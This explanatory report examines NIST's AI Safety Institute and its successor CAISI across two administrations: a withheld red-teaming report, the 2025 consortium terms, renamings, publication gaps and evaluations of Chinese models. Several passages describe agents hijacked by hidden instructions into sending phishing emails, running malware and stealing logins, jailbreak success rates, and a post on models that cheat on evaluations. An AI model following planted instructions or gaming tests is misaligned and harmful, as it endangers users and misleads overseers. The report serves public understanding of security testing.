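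Disruption in 2025 could have lengthened the delay. In February, Fortune relayed reports by Axios and Bloomberg that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. ARIA also lost its leader, and a manuscript can easily stall when the person responsible for it leaves. Reva Schwartz headed the programme in 2024, but Kennedy and colleagues list her at a private company, Civitaas Insights, in 2025, and she is not an author of the pilot report.

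Delay does not fit the rest of the evidence as well. WIRED's sources said that the report was complete and that withholding it was a deliberate choice. The pilot report, which came from the same programme and covered earlier work by the same testers, was published despite the same upheaval. Delay may explain the first few months, but it does not by itself explain why the report was still unpublished in late 2025. That would take another cause, such as the loss of a sponsor or a decision not to proceed.

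### The other documents WIRED mentioned

The other documents that officials reportedly held back cannot be identified. None of the four released texts in the table can be among them, unless officials held one back at first and later allowed its release. The second draft of AI 800-1 is not among them either, because the institute released it for public comment.

Any other withheld documents might include results from the planned second phase of the ARIA pilot or from the full evaluation due in spring 2025. But NIST may have cancelled or postponed those tests, or folded the second phase into the published report, so there may have been no separate results to withhold. Without the documents' titles, the claim that there were several rests on WIRED's sources alone. If true, it would support a general policy of caution as the explanation more than an objection to the Arlington report in particular.

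### What the public lost

In the blogger's view, the loss was the record of the vulnerabilities and the attacks that exposed them. Other developers could have tried those attacks on their own products while the attacks were still new. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises are especially useful to small and medium-sized companies that cannot afford to red-team their products. Such companies had no access to what the four participants learned.

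NIST's own testers could also have used the results. In an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST division chief Mark Przybocki said that red-teaming findings "can inform future evaluations" of unanticipated impacts. The report's comments on AI 600-1 would also have helped anyone revising that guide.

The organisers presented a paper at a workshop of the same security conference in 2025 and said that their talk covered the Arlington findings, so the audience may have heard some of them. The written paper omits those findings and does not name the event's government partner. Even for the online stage, it first describes the partner as "a prominent national metrology institution", though it names NIST a few sentences later.

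The acknowledgements thank partners "who have chosen to remain anonymous". That suggests the government partner asked not to be named, although the phrase covers three exercises and may refer to someone else. The partner may not have been NIST alone. In *Red Teaming 2*, the blogger recalled talking at the event to people from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House science office. The White House therefore knew of the exercise, but this doesn't show that it had any say over the report.

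### Records that would settle the question

A few kinds of record would separate the explanations:

- The final manuscript and its dated drafts would show whether the testers finished before 20 January 2025, and how much of the text dealt with bias or misinformation.
- NIST's internal review file would show whether anyone submitted the report and what the reviewers decided. An approved report that never came out would rule out a quality problem. If nobody submitted it, the decision came earlier or the work simply lapsed.
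- Messages between NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House from November 2024 to January 2025 would be the best evidence of motive. Later messages would show whether the new leaders ever considered the report.
- The agreement between Humane Intelligence and its government partner would show who owned the report. If the organisers were free to publish it themselves, a government decision would not fully explain its absence.

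Under the Commerce order, a NIST employee could also ask why the agency refused their paper. But the testers were volunteers, and it is unclear whether any NIST employee was an author.

Outsiders would have to rely mainly on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold many internal deliberations. In a recent case on a different subject, the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records on the administration's voluntary framework for AI testing and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents anyway.

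## What did the 2025 instructions remove, and what did they add?

In early March 2025, less than two months after Trump took office, NIST sent an updated research agreement to members of the institute's research consortium. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and stopped encouraging work on discrimination by AI models. It added an instruction for scientists to focus on "reducing ideological bias". These terms covered what NIST asked outside partners to study. They could discourage research that would otherwise have led to a publication, but they were not political clearance, because they did not block finished texts.

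NIST announced the consortium in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and launched it in early 2024. The Biden administration wanted it to support "safe and trustworthy AI", according to The National. The first members, listed by NIST (2024), included Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Bank of America, several universities and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. It later grew to more than 280 member organisations.

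### The March 2025 agreement

WIRED reported the new terms in March, and by late April the Associated Press had its own copy. NIST gives its agreement template to qualifying applicants, so the public knows the 2025 terms mainly from the press. The Associated Press's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025) quotes the new document. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* describes the old one, and the trade magazine B&T summarised WIRED's article.

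| Subject | Earlier agreement | March 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected skills | Included "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" | None of the three |
| Bias | Strong encouragement to find and fix discriminatory behaviour relating to gender, race, age or economic inequality | "Reducing ideological bias" |
| Synthetic content | Tools for tracing where content came from and labelling what AI had made | No mention |
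| Purpose | Safe and trustworthy AI | To "enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" |
| National interest | None reported | One working group to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position" |

The evidence that the skills were deleted is good, because the Associated Press worked from the document itself and its account matches WIRED's. Some coverage went further than the quoted words support. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, but the Associated Press described only a deletion from NIST's appeal for collaborators and an instruction about what to focus on. Removing fairness from a list of wanted skills signals to researchers that NIST is no longer interested in it, but does not forbid them to study it.

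The deletion of work on synthetic content is the hardest to connect with ideology, because tracing tools don't judge whether a statement is true. A tool might record in an image file which program produced the picture, so that a viewer could tell a generated photograph of a politician from a real one. B&T described the lost tools as ones that would track and identify misinformation and deepfakes, which sounds more like policing speech. None of the three accounts reports NIST's reason for dropping this work.

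The new wording came from politics, which readers can check in public documents. The 2024 Republican platform, which The National quoted, promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It set a policy of promoting "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" and called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The March agreement repeated parts of both phrases from the order.

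The match does not show who made the change. White House or Commerce Department staff may have asked for it, or managers at NIST may have copied the order's language to protect the consortium. Similarly, the officials who held back the Arlington report may have acted on a guess about the incoming administration.

### Whom the agreement binds

A research agreement binds NIST and the organisation that signs it. Individuals cannot join the consortium on their own, and under the current rules each member must name everyone who contributes. If a university's computer science department takes part, the terms apply to the people named and the work they do for the consortium. They don't apply to a sociologist at the same university who studies biased hiring software and isn't named.

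Nothing in the reported wording stops members from doing their own research, such as a company testing its own model for racial bias or a non-profit publishing a study of deepfakes that it paid for itself. NIST has little financial leverage over members, because the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but not money.

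The pressure on members came from other government actions. By April 2025 the administration had cut hundreds of science, technology and health grants that touched on diversity, according to the Associated Press. The House Judiciary Committee had also subpoenaed 15 technology companies about their past efforts to "advance equity" in AI. A university that depended on federal grants could reasonably read the agreement as a warning that applied beyond the consortium.

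NIST's own scientists do not sign these agreements, and their managers assign their work. In April, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners.

### The orders and the renaming

Trump's repeal of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI ended a requirement that companies share safety data on advanced systems with the government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Executive Order 14179 then directed officials to review existing AI policies for obstacles to innovation and write a new national plan within 180 days.

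Politicians outside the White House were already moving away from the word "safety". Some lawmakers had backed a bipartisan bill to rename the institute, and in February 2025 the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte said he would reintroduce legislation to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, Axios (2025) reported. The same month, Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Tech Policy Press quoted a statement that the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks.

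Lutnick renamed the American institute in June. In the title of his statement, the Commerce Department called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and he said it would help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure to national security standards. Earlier, at his confirmation hearing, he had praised NIST's scientists as some of the greatest in the world, according to Fortune.

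Lutnick justified the change by saying that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the institute could not regulate anyone. His statement makes more sense as a signal to other countries, whose regulation he also attacked.

The renaming left the institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks in place. NIST describes the unit as "re-established" in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and reports that the taskforce, which it set up under Biden to test models for national security risks, has kept growing. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the institute:

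- supporting the spread of AI through the US economy;
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

The first three are about economic and strategic advantage, and none concerns how AI systems treat the people they are used on. In March 2025, a clause about "America's global AI position" applied to one working group. A year later, it had become much of the institute's programme. In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships with AI developers to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan.

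### The Action Plan and NIST's risk framework

The White House published that plan, America's AI Action Plan, in July 2025. It instructed NIST to remove three subjects from the AI Risk Management Framework, and Brookings listed them as misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI); and climate change. This was a more direct intervention than the March agreement because it told NIST to delete material from a technical guide it had already published.

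The effect of the deletions would depend on how literally NIST read the instruction. One heading in the framework calls for organisations to prioritise workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", and NIST would clearly have to remove it. But the framework also lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The plan's list does not mention fairness or harmful bias, so NIST could keep that part and still comply. It could also decide that fairness belongs under diversity and remove it.

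Much of NIST's material on the other two subjects is in AI 600-1, which has a category each for information integrity and environmental impacts. A literal edit might delete the word "misinformation" but keep the advice on spotting falsehoods at scale, while a broader one would remove two of the twelve categories.

It is unclear whether NIST has made the revision. None of the six task groups it announced for the consortium in May 2026 was assigned the revision, although NIST staff could do it without the consortium. The framework is voluntary, so organisations that built their procedures on the 2023 text have no legal duty to follow any new version.

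### The consortium in 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from the name. NIST presented this as an expansion, with more emphasis on innovation and promoting American AI, and said that some of the earlier work would continue. The change carried out a recommendation in the Action Plan, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment.

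NIST's current call for members omits more of the 2023 call than the three terms removed in March 2025. Its skills list, updated in October 2026, also lacks trustworthy AI, red teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods (which study a system together with the people and institutions around it). NIST added security vulnerabilities and kept measurement, governance, explainability, psychometrics and economic analysis. This list, at least, also omits "ideological bias", the main addition of 2025, which had replaced the three terms.

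The six task groups look more like the old programme than the skills list does. One will develop a toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use with ARIA, the programme behind the 2024 red-teaming pilot. The group will work on annotation, in which human assessors label test results. ARIA needs help with this because the pilot's assessors were often undecided. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

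A third group, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Despite the word "bias" in its title, it does not study discrimination. It aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis, and it covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST was therefore still using the word "misinformation" in a programme ten months after the White House had told it to remove the word from its framework. The most likely explanation is that chatbots misleading intelligence analysts are a security problem, even though chatbots misleading voters had become a political subject.

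It is hard to establish what the consortium did between March 2025 and May 2026. FedScoop noted that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In July 2026, NIST wrote that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that little had been happening. The 2025 terms may therefore have affected few projects.

The 2026 amendment also restricts what members may tell the public. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* contains a fixed statement that members may use about their participation, followed by the instruction "Any further public statements should not be made." Members may repost material about the consortium only if NIST published it first. A member who wants to publish an opinion article must send the draft to NIST, whose staff will coordinate with its public affairs office "to review and clear the request".

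The approved statement is ordinary. It includes a notice that NIST does not endorse any product, and a company could easily use its membership to imply the opposite. The review of opinion articles is more troubling, because NIST does not specify which subjects need clearance or on what grounds it might refuse. The rule could be read to cover only articles about the consortium, but a broader reading would let a government press office hold back a university researcher's criticism of federal AI policy. Refusing an article because the administration disliked its argument would come very close to political clearance, applied to people who do not work for the government.

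### "Super Intelligence"

The next instruction on vocabulary was Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which changed no research priorities. It replaced "AI" with "SI" in official texts. It also said agencies "will not acknowledge" the older terms "in any applicable setting", according to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, because the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until about 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to adopt.

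The administration's reasons were about image. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and that the White House argued in a fact sheet that the new name conveys the technology's true capabilities.

The term is a problem for a measurement agency because researchers already use it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that scientists mean a system that outperforms people at every conceivable task, which no existing model does. NIST's web page now asks consortium applicants for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology", and readers need to know about the order to understand that this covers an ordinary chatbot. The switch was still incomplete in late October,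 when the same page called the group the NIST AI Consortium and asked applicants what "AI expertise" they would bring.

### The administration's case and its critics

The administration has a good argument that elected governments may set research priorities. The Republican platform announced the change before the election, NIST belongs to the executive branch, and President Biden had set the earlier priorities, including the institute's founding task.

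Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, has also argued that the old priorities were political. In April 2025 he said Biden's AI policies had been "promoting social divisions and redistribution in the name of equity". That July, FedScoop reported that he wanted NIST to go "back to basics" and focus on standards and measurement, after which industry could run whatever evaluations it wanted.

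When the Associated Press asked for examples of what Kratsios meant, the administration quoted several, including a line from a Biden-era research strategy warning that AI systems without proper controls can "exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes". That line is a weak example because it makes a claim about what software can do, which researchers can test, and does not propose redistributing anything.

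Google's Gemini image generator is a better example. Without safeguards, it favoured lighter-skinned faces and men when asked to depict people in various professions. Google added safeguards in early 2024 but overcorrected, and requests for American founding fathers produced men who appeared to be Black, Asian or Native American. Vice President JD Vance cited this in Paris in February 2025 to argue that American AI must be free of ideological bias. He had a point, since Google's effort to make its product fairer had made it less accurate.

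Critics answer that nobody will fix discrimination unless someone measures it. Averages can hide it. A face-matching program might make errors on 1% of test photographs overall. If nine in ten of those photographs show people from one group, for whom the error rate is 0.5%, the rate for everyone else is 5.5%, eleven times as high. Developers see this gap only if they break down the results by group, which is largely what a fairness test requires.

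In 2019, during Trump's first term, government scientists doing this kind of work found that facial recognition performed unevenly by race, gender or age. The finding mattered in practice because American police have wrongfully arrested Black men based on false face matches. Its timing also undercuts the claim that such research is partisan.

It is less certain how much research the 2025 terms prevented. Ellis Monk, the Harvard sociologist whose skin-tone scale Google uses, told the Associated Press that the scale was safe because it was already in dozens of products. He called Google's wish to sell its products worldwide "kind of DEI-immune", but he worried about money for future projects. In an article that FIPA reposted about the later procurement order, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference's civil rights and technology centre described companies as already capitulating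 to the administration's other directives. Neither gave an example of a study that the consortium had dropped.

The commercial incentive that reassures Monk works only where the people an AI system fails are customers who can go elsewhere. A job applicant whom a screening program rejects, or a suspect whom an AI system misidentifies, did not choose the product and cannot switch to another. Public measurement matters most in those cases, and the critics' argument is stronger there.

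### Can anyone measure "ideological bias"?

Neither the quoted parts of the March 2025 agreement nor Executive Order 14179 defines "ideological bias". The closest thing to a definition came in a July 2025 order that barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias. It defined such bias through examples, including diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism", according to Michigan Public (2025). The Action Plan called for leading models to be "founded on American values" but did not specify which ones, as Fortune (2025) noted.

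A tester can use a list of suspect ideas to choose which subjects to ask about, but not to decide which answers are biased. If a user asks whether diversity programmes increase the hiring of minority candidates, one chatbot might summarise the studies, including those that found an effect, while another might decline to discuss the subject. A tester working from the list could mark the first as biased for presenting the idea favourably, or the second for withholding evidence.

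Trump's description of the goal, AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", has a similar problem. When the evidence on a disputed question favours one party's position, a truthful answer will not treat the parties equally, so a tester has to know which aim comes first.

The old vocabulary was not precise either. Statisticians define fairness in several ways, and a system can satisfy one definition while failing another. For example, a lender's model might approve equal shares of two groups but make more mistakes about one of them. Still, each definition yields a number that another laboratory can check, and people can openly debate the values involved in choosing between definitions.

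Testers could also break "ideological bias" into narrower questions. They could ask a model for a speech supporting a Republican bill and one supporting a Democratic bill, and compare how often it refuses. They could check its output against documented facts, which would have caught Gemini's inaccurate images of the founding fathers. The institute has shown it can test for a specific kind of bias, since it later tested Chinese models for misleading Communist Party narratives.

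Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office for part of Biden's term, told the Associated Press that worrying about ideological bias means accepting that algorithmic bias exists, though she expected politics to keep the two problems apart. The same method can test for both, which supports her first point. Researchers can change the party in a request for a speech or the name on a job application and compare the results, and the consortium could run both tests. NIST's list of wanted skills for 2026 mentions neither fairness nor ideological bias.

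## What did the institute publish up to mid-2026, and what did it leave out?

Between mid-2024 and June 2026 the institute released at least 15 technical documents, five of them model assessments. It published the two assessments of American models in the last weeks of 2024, and the three published under Trump all cover Chinese models. In May 2026 NIST said the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, so most of its testing never led to a public report. Company secrecy and caution about dangerous findings can explain much of that gap, but they are a weaker explanation for why reports on American models stopped.

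### The record to June 2026

NIST has no single dated list of the institute's work. The news list on its website gives short descriptions without dates, and some research posts appear only on its *CAISI Research Blog*. The table below combines the two and adds the dates on the assessments. Dates marked "about" are estimates from the order of the entries or from references in later posts. The table leaves out agreements, meetings, hiring calls and requests for comment.

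| Date | Text | Administration | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| About summer 2024 | AI 800-1, first draft guidance | Biden | Misuse |
| 19 November 2024 | Assessment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the British institute | Biden | Misuse, security |
| 18 December 2024 | Assessment of OpenAI's o1, with the British institute | Biden | Misuse |
| January 2025 | AI 800-1, second draft guidance | Biden | Misuse |
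| About January 2025 | Post on the hijacking of AI agents | Probably Biden | Security |
| 30 September 2025 | Assessment of three DeepSeek models | Trump | Foreign models, security |
| 12 December 2025 | Assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking | Trump | Foreign models |
| December 2025 | Post on models that cheat on evaluations | Trump | Measurement |
| About the turn of 2026 | Post on measurement science | Trump | Measurement |
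| About early 2026 | Post on tools for analysing test transcripts | Trump | Measurement |
| About early 2026 | Post on a red-teaming competition | Trump | Security |
| About early 2026 | Key practices from an international network of institutes | Trump | Measurement |
| About early 2026 | AI 800-3, report on the statistics of evaluations | Trump | Measurement |
| About early 2026 | AI 800-4, report on AI systems after deployment | Trump | Monitoring |
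| 1 May 2026 | Assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Trump | Foreign models |

The institute's output fell after the change of administration but later recovered. It released five texts in roughly the last half-year of Biden's term and ten under Trump, all ten within about seven months from the end of September 2025. In the long gap between the hijacking post and the DeepSeek assessment, NIST's news list has one entry, on the institute's work with American developers. That entry refers to the AI Action Plan, so it cannot date from before July 2025.

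The subjects of the institute's publications changed more than their volume. Four of the five Biden-era texts dealt mainly with misuse. Under Trump, half the texts were about how to measure AI systems and three were about Chinese models.

AI 800-1, the guidance for developers on managing misuse, went through two drafts in about six months, and NIST's lists show no final version. No official has given a reason. The administration's dislike of anything resembling regulation might explain it, as might the loss of staff. The 2025 instructions do not obviously explain it, because they kept weapons and cyberattacks among the institute's tasks.

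None of the 15 texts is mainly about bias or synthetic content, under either president. NIST covered both in AI 600-1, which the table omits because it is a general NIST document. The institute's list is therefore of little use for judging how the 2025 deletions affected fairness research. The effect would show up in the wider agency's work, in the consortium, or as studies that nobody started.

The table also gives a short blog post the same weight as a long assessment. It may be incomplete, since NIST's descriptions clearly identify AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 but no AI 800-2. It omits work by the rest of the agency, and a search of NIST's AI publications returned 286 entries, the latest from August 2026. Most importantly, it lists only released texts, so it would not show any that were blocked.

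### More than 40 evaluations and five public reports

In its May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements, NIST wrote that the institute had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. By then the institute had published five assessments, covering seven models. On that count, fewer than one in eight evaluations led to a public report.

The true share may be lower. NIST gave the figure of 40 while describing its agreements with developers, so it may not include tests of Chinese open-weight models, which the institute can download without an agreement. In that case, only two of the 40 tests, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, led to a public assessment, which is less than 5%.

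NIST has not defined what counts as an evaluation. Tests of three successive versions of one model might count as three evaluations, even if one report could cover them all. The phrase "such evaluations" also follows "post-deployment assessment and other research", so some of the 40 may never have been suitable for a separate report. The unpublished evaluations are therefore not all withheld publications. Some probably ended in a briefing or notes for the developer, with no text written for the public.

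Company confidentiality is the most obvious ordinary reason for the gap. A public report on an unreleased model would reveal to competitors that it exists and roughly what it can do. The 2024 assessments avoided this problem because they were made public after the models were released. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the two institutes gave their findings to Anthropic before the model's release on 22 October, and the public overview followed four weeks later. If a company never releases a model, or releases it in a different form, there may never be a suitable time to publish.

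Another reason to withhold results is that publishing them could be dangerous. Developers frequently give the institute versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A detailed account of what such a version can do might help someone choose a tool for an attack. In the 2024 reports, the American institute described its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in general terms, including the finding that the model sometimes beat human experts on research questions when it had bioinformatics tools. The British institute did not publish its biology results for either model. NIST gave no reason for the British decision, but the most likely one is caution about dangerous information.

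Some findings reached the public by other routes. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI had described the two institutes' work in a blog post and that testing with NIST had revealed two novel vulnerabilities. Such posts are useful, but the company chooses what to disclose. The institute's assessments of Chinese models also include comparison scores for American models, mostly on ability.

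An institute can publish something about its tests even when the details are confidential or hazardous. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled two years of test results and was the institute's first public analysis of trends across the models it had tested. CAISI, the American institute, came closest to this with a post on a red-teaming competition. It reported that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least once. CAISI did not say in the post which model did worst. NIST's lists contain no similar summary of CAISI's 40 evaluations.

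The time needed to write reports is a weaker explanation. In 2024 and 2025, when the institute published an assessment of a single new model, it did so about two to five weeks after the model's release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* came out after 13 days, and it explains that the version the institutes tested had trouble using software tools and that a better-optimised one might score higher.

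After December 2024, the public mainly lost independent information on the safeguards of particular American models. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report, the American institute wrote that publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. It has published nothing comparable on a named American model since.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

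The best-known assessment covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. The institute compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a score. Some were public, and the institute had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

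| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than leading American models |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique, against 8% for American models |
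| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

The cost comparison used GPT-5 mini as the American model, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The security news site iHLS reported that the institute tested political content by asking 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and that results were similar in English and Chinese.

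The hijacking tests involved agents, which are models that can act for a user, for example by sending emails. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In a simulation, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The jailbreaking result is easier to interpret than the hijacking one because NIST gave both percentages. For hijacking, "twelve times more likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, a difference that would matter to a company deciding whether to use the model. The political result is also a ratio, so it gives little indication of how often an ordinary user would get a misleading answer.

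The jailbreaking figures matter most to companies that build products on DeepSeek's models. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has easier options than jailbreaking. The institute later acknowledged in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist hostile prompts.

### Findings and press language

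Commerce Secretary Lutnick's claims went beyond what the evaluators had measured. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluators were more cautious. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, they said that growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk", and called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

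The institute's scores support "far behind" in some areas but not in others. In December 2025 it reprinted results for the same models beside those of Kimi K2 Thinking. In that table, GPT-5 scored 73.5 on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they scored 89.8 and 89. V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks, a science test and both mathematics tests, which a reader would not expect from Lutnick's statement alone.

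Some press coverage mixed the two kinds of statement. *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (South China Morning Post, 2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report. In NIST's announcement, the phrase appears in a quotation from Lutnick, although the description of the institute's tasks also refers to "adversary AI systems". *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) included "slower" among the study's warnings, but NIST's key findings contain nothing about speed.

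Critics have made mistakes as well. The firm Winsome Marketing complained that the report did not specify which Communist Party narratives the institute had tested or how it had judged accuracy. NIST's announcement does leave this out, but the Kimi K2 page refers readers to a section of the full DeepSeek report for the method. The page also describes a score, the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Outsiders can therefore examine the procedure, though this does not settle whether the institute chose fair questions.

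### Did policy choose the subject?

Policy influenced which models the institute wrote about, and NIST said so. The institute evaluated DeepSeek in response to the AI Action Plan, which directs it to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. The plan also directs it to work with American developers, which led to agreements and private testing but no public assessment of an American model.

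The DeepSeek results were also politically useful. Supporters of a harder line welcomed them, and one told Axios that they confirmed what people had long warned about Chinese models. Officials were meanwhile arguing over how far to restrict such models. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, relying partly on unnamed sources who spoke to Axios, reported that the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI companies on a list that would have required Americans to get a licence for those companies' software. Other officials considered an advisory against Chinese models, or an order making American companies liable for security breaches when they hosted them. Officials who feared harm to innovation blocked these ideas. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, argued that the campaign against Chinese models mainly helped OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly".

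None of this shows that the numbers are wrong, and no published account describes an official changing any of them. The institute also had a practical reason to write about Chinese models, because it could download them and publish its results without negotiating with anyone. Independent testing of these models is useful, since a developer's own results may make its product look better than it is.

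The later assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best evidence that the institute's measurements can be independent of the policy. DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The institute placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the institute explained that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

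The institute estimated overall ability with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The institute then put the models' abilities on a scale where each extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time.

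These scores depend on how the fields are weighted. The institute gave five fields equal weight, but two of them, cyber and abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark each. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 on both, solving 32% of the cyber tasks against 46% and scoring 46% on abstract reasoning against 63%. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but together they counted for no more than the single cyber benchmark. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics and science would put the gap at less than eight months. Outsiders also cannot rerun the whole comparison, because one software benchmark is private and access to the abstract reasoning test is restricted.

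The weights were at least public, and the institute reported results that did not fit Lutnick's position. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In 2025 the cost comparison had favoured the American model. The institute had also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, which is less alarming for American users.

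A joint test with the British institute offers some outside support. In July 2026, after the administration had told the institute to stop publishing assessments, the two bodies released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). On average, Moonshot AI's new model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes warned that the simulation had no active defenders and that the estimate of overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark.

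The stronger criticism therefore concerns selection. Accurate reports on one country's models can still mislead if there are no similar reports on the other's. Readers learned what share of malicious requests one Chinese model answered after a jailbreak, but saw only a single average, 8%, for the American models. They could reasonably conclude that American safeguards were generally sound, even though the institute had reported that participants in Gray Swan's red-teaming competition hijacked every leading model they attacked. This selection leaves the public record lopsided, but it is not political clearance, because an administration is entitled to set research priorities.

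### Staff losses as a rival explanation

Leadership departures in early 2025 could explain the long gap in the institute's output without any decision to suppress work. Laurie Locascio stepped down as head of NIST at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly announced in February that she was leaving the institute. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, noted that neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent leader by 20 February.

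The threatened dismissals at NIST were especially dangerous for the institute because the administration was targeting employees on probation, typically those in their first year. The institute was so new that most of its staff were on probation. Axios could not establish whether officials wanted to cut the institute because of its subject or because its people were the easiest to fire. Both articles appeared before the cuts, so neither gives the number of people who lost their jobs. Axios also noted that other agencies had dismissed people and then brought them back.

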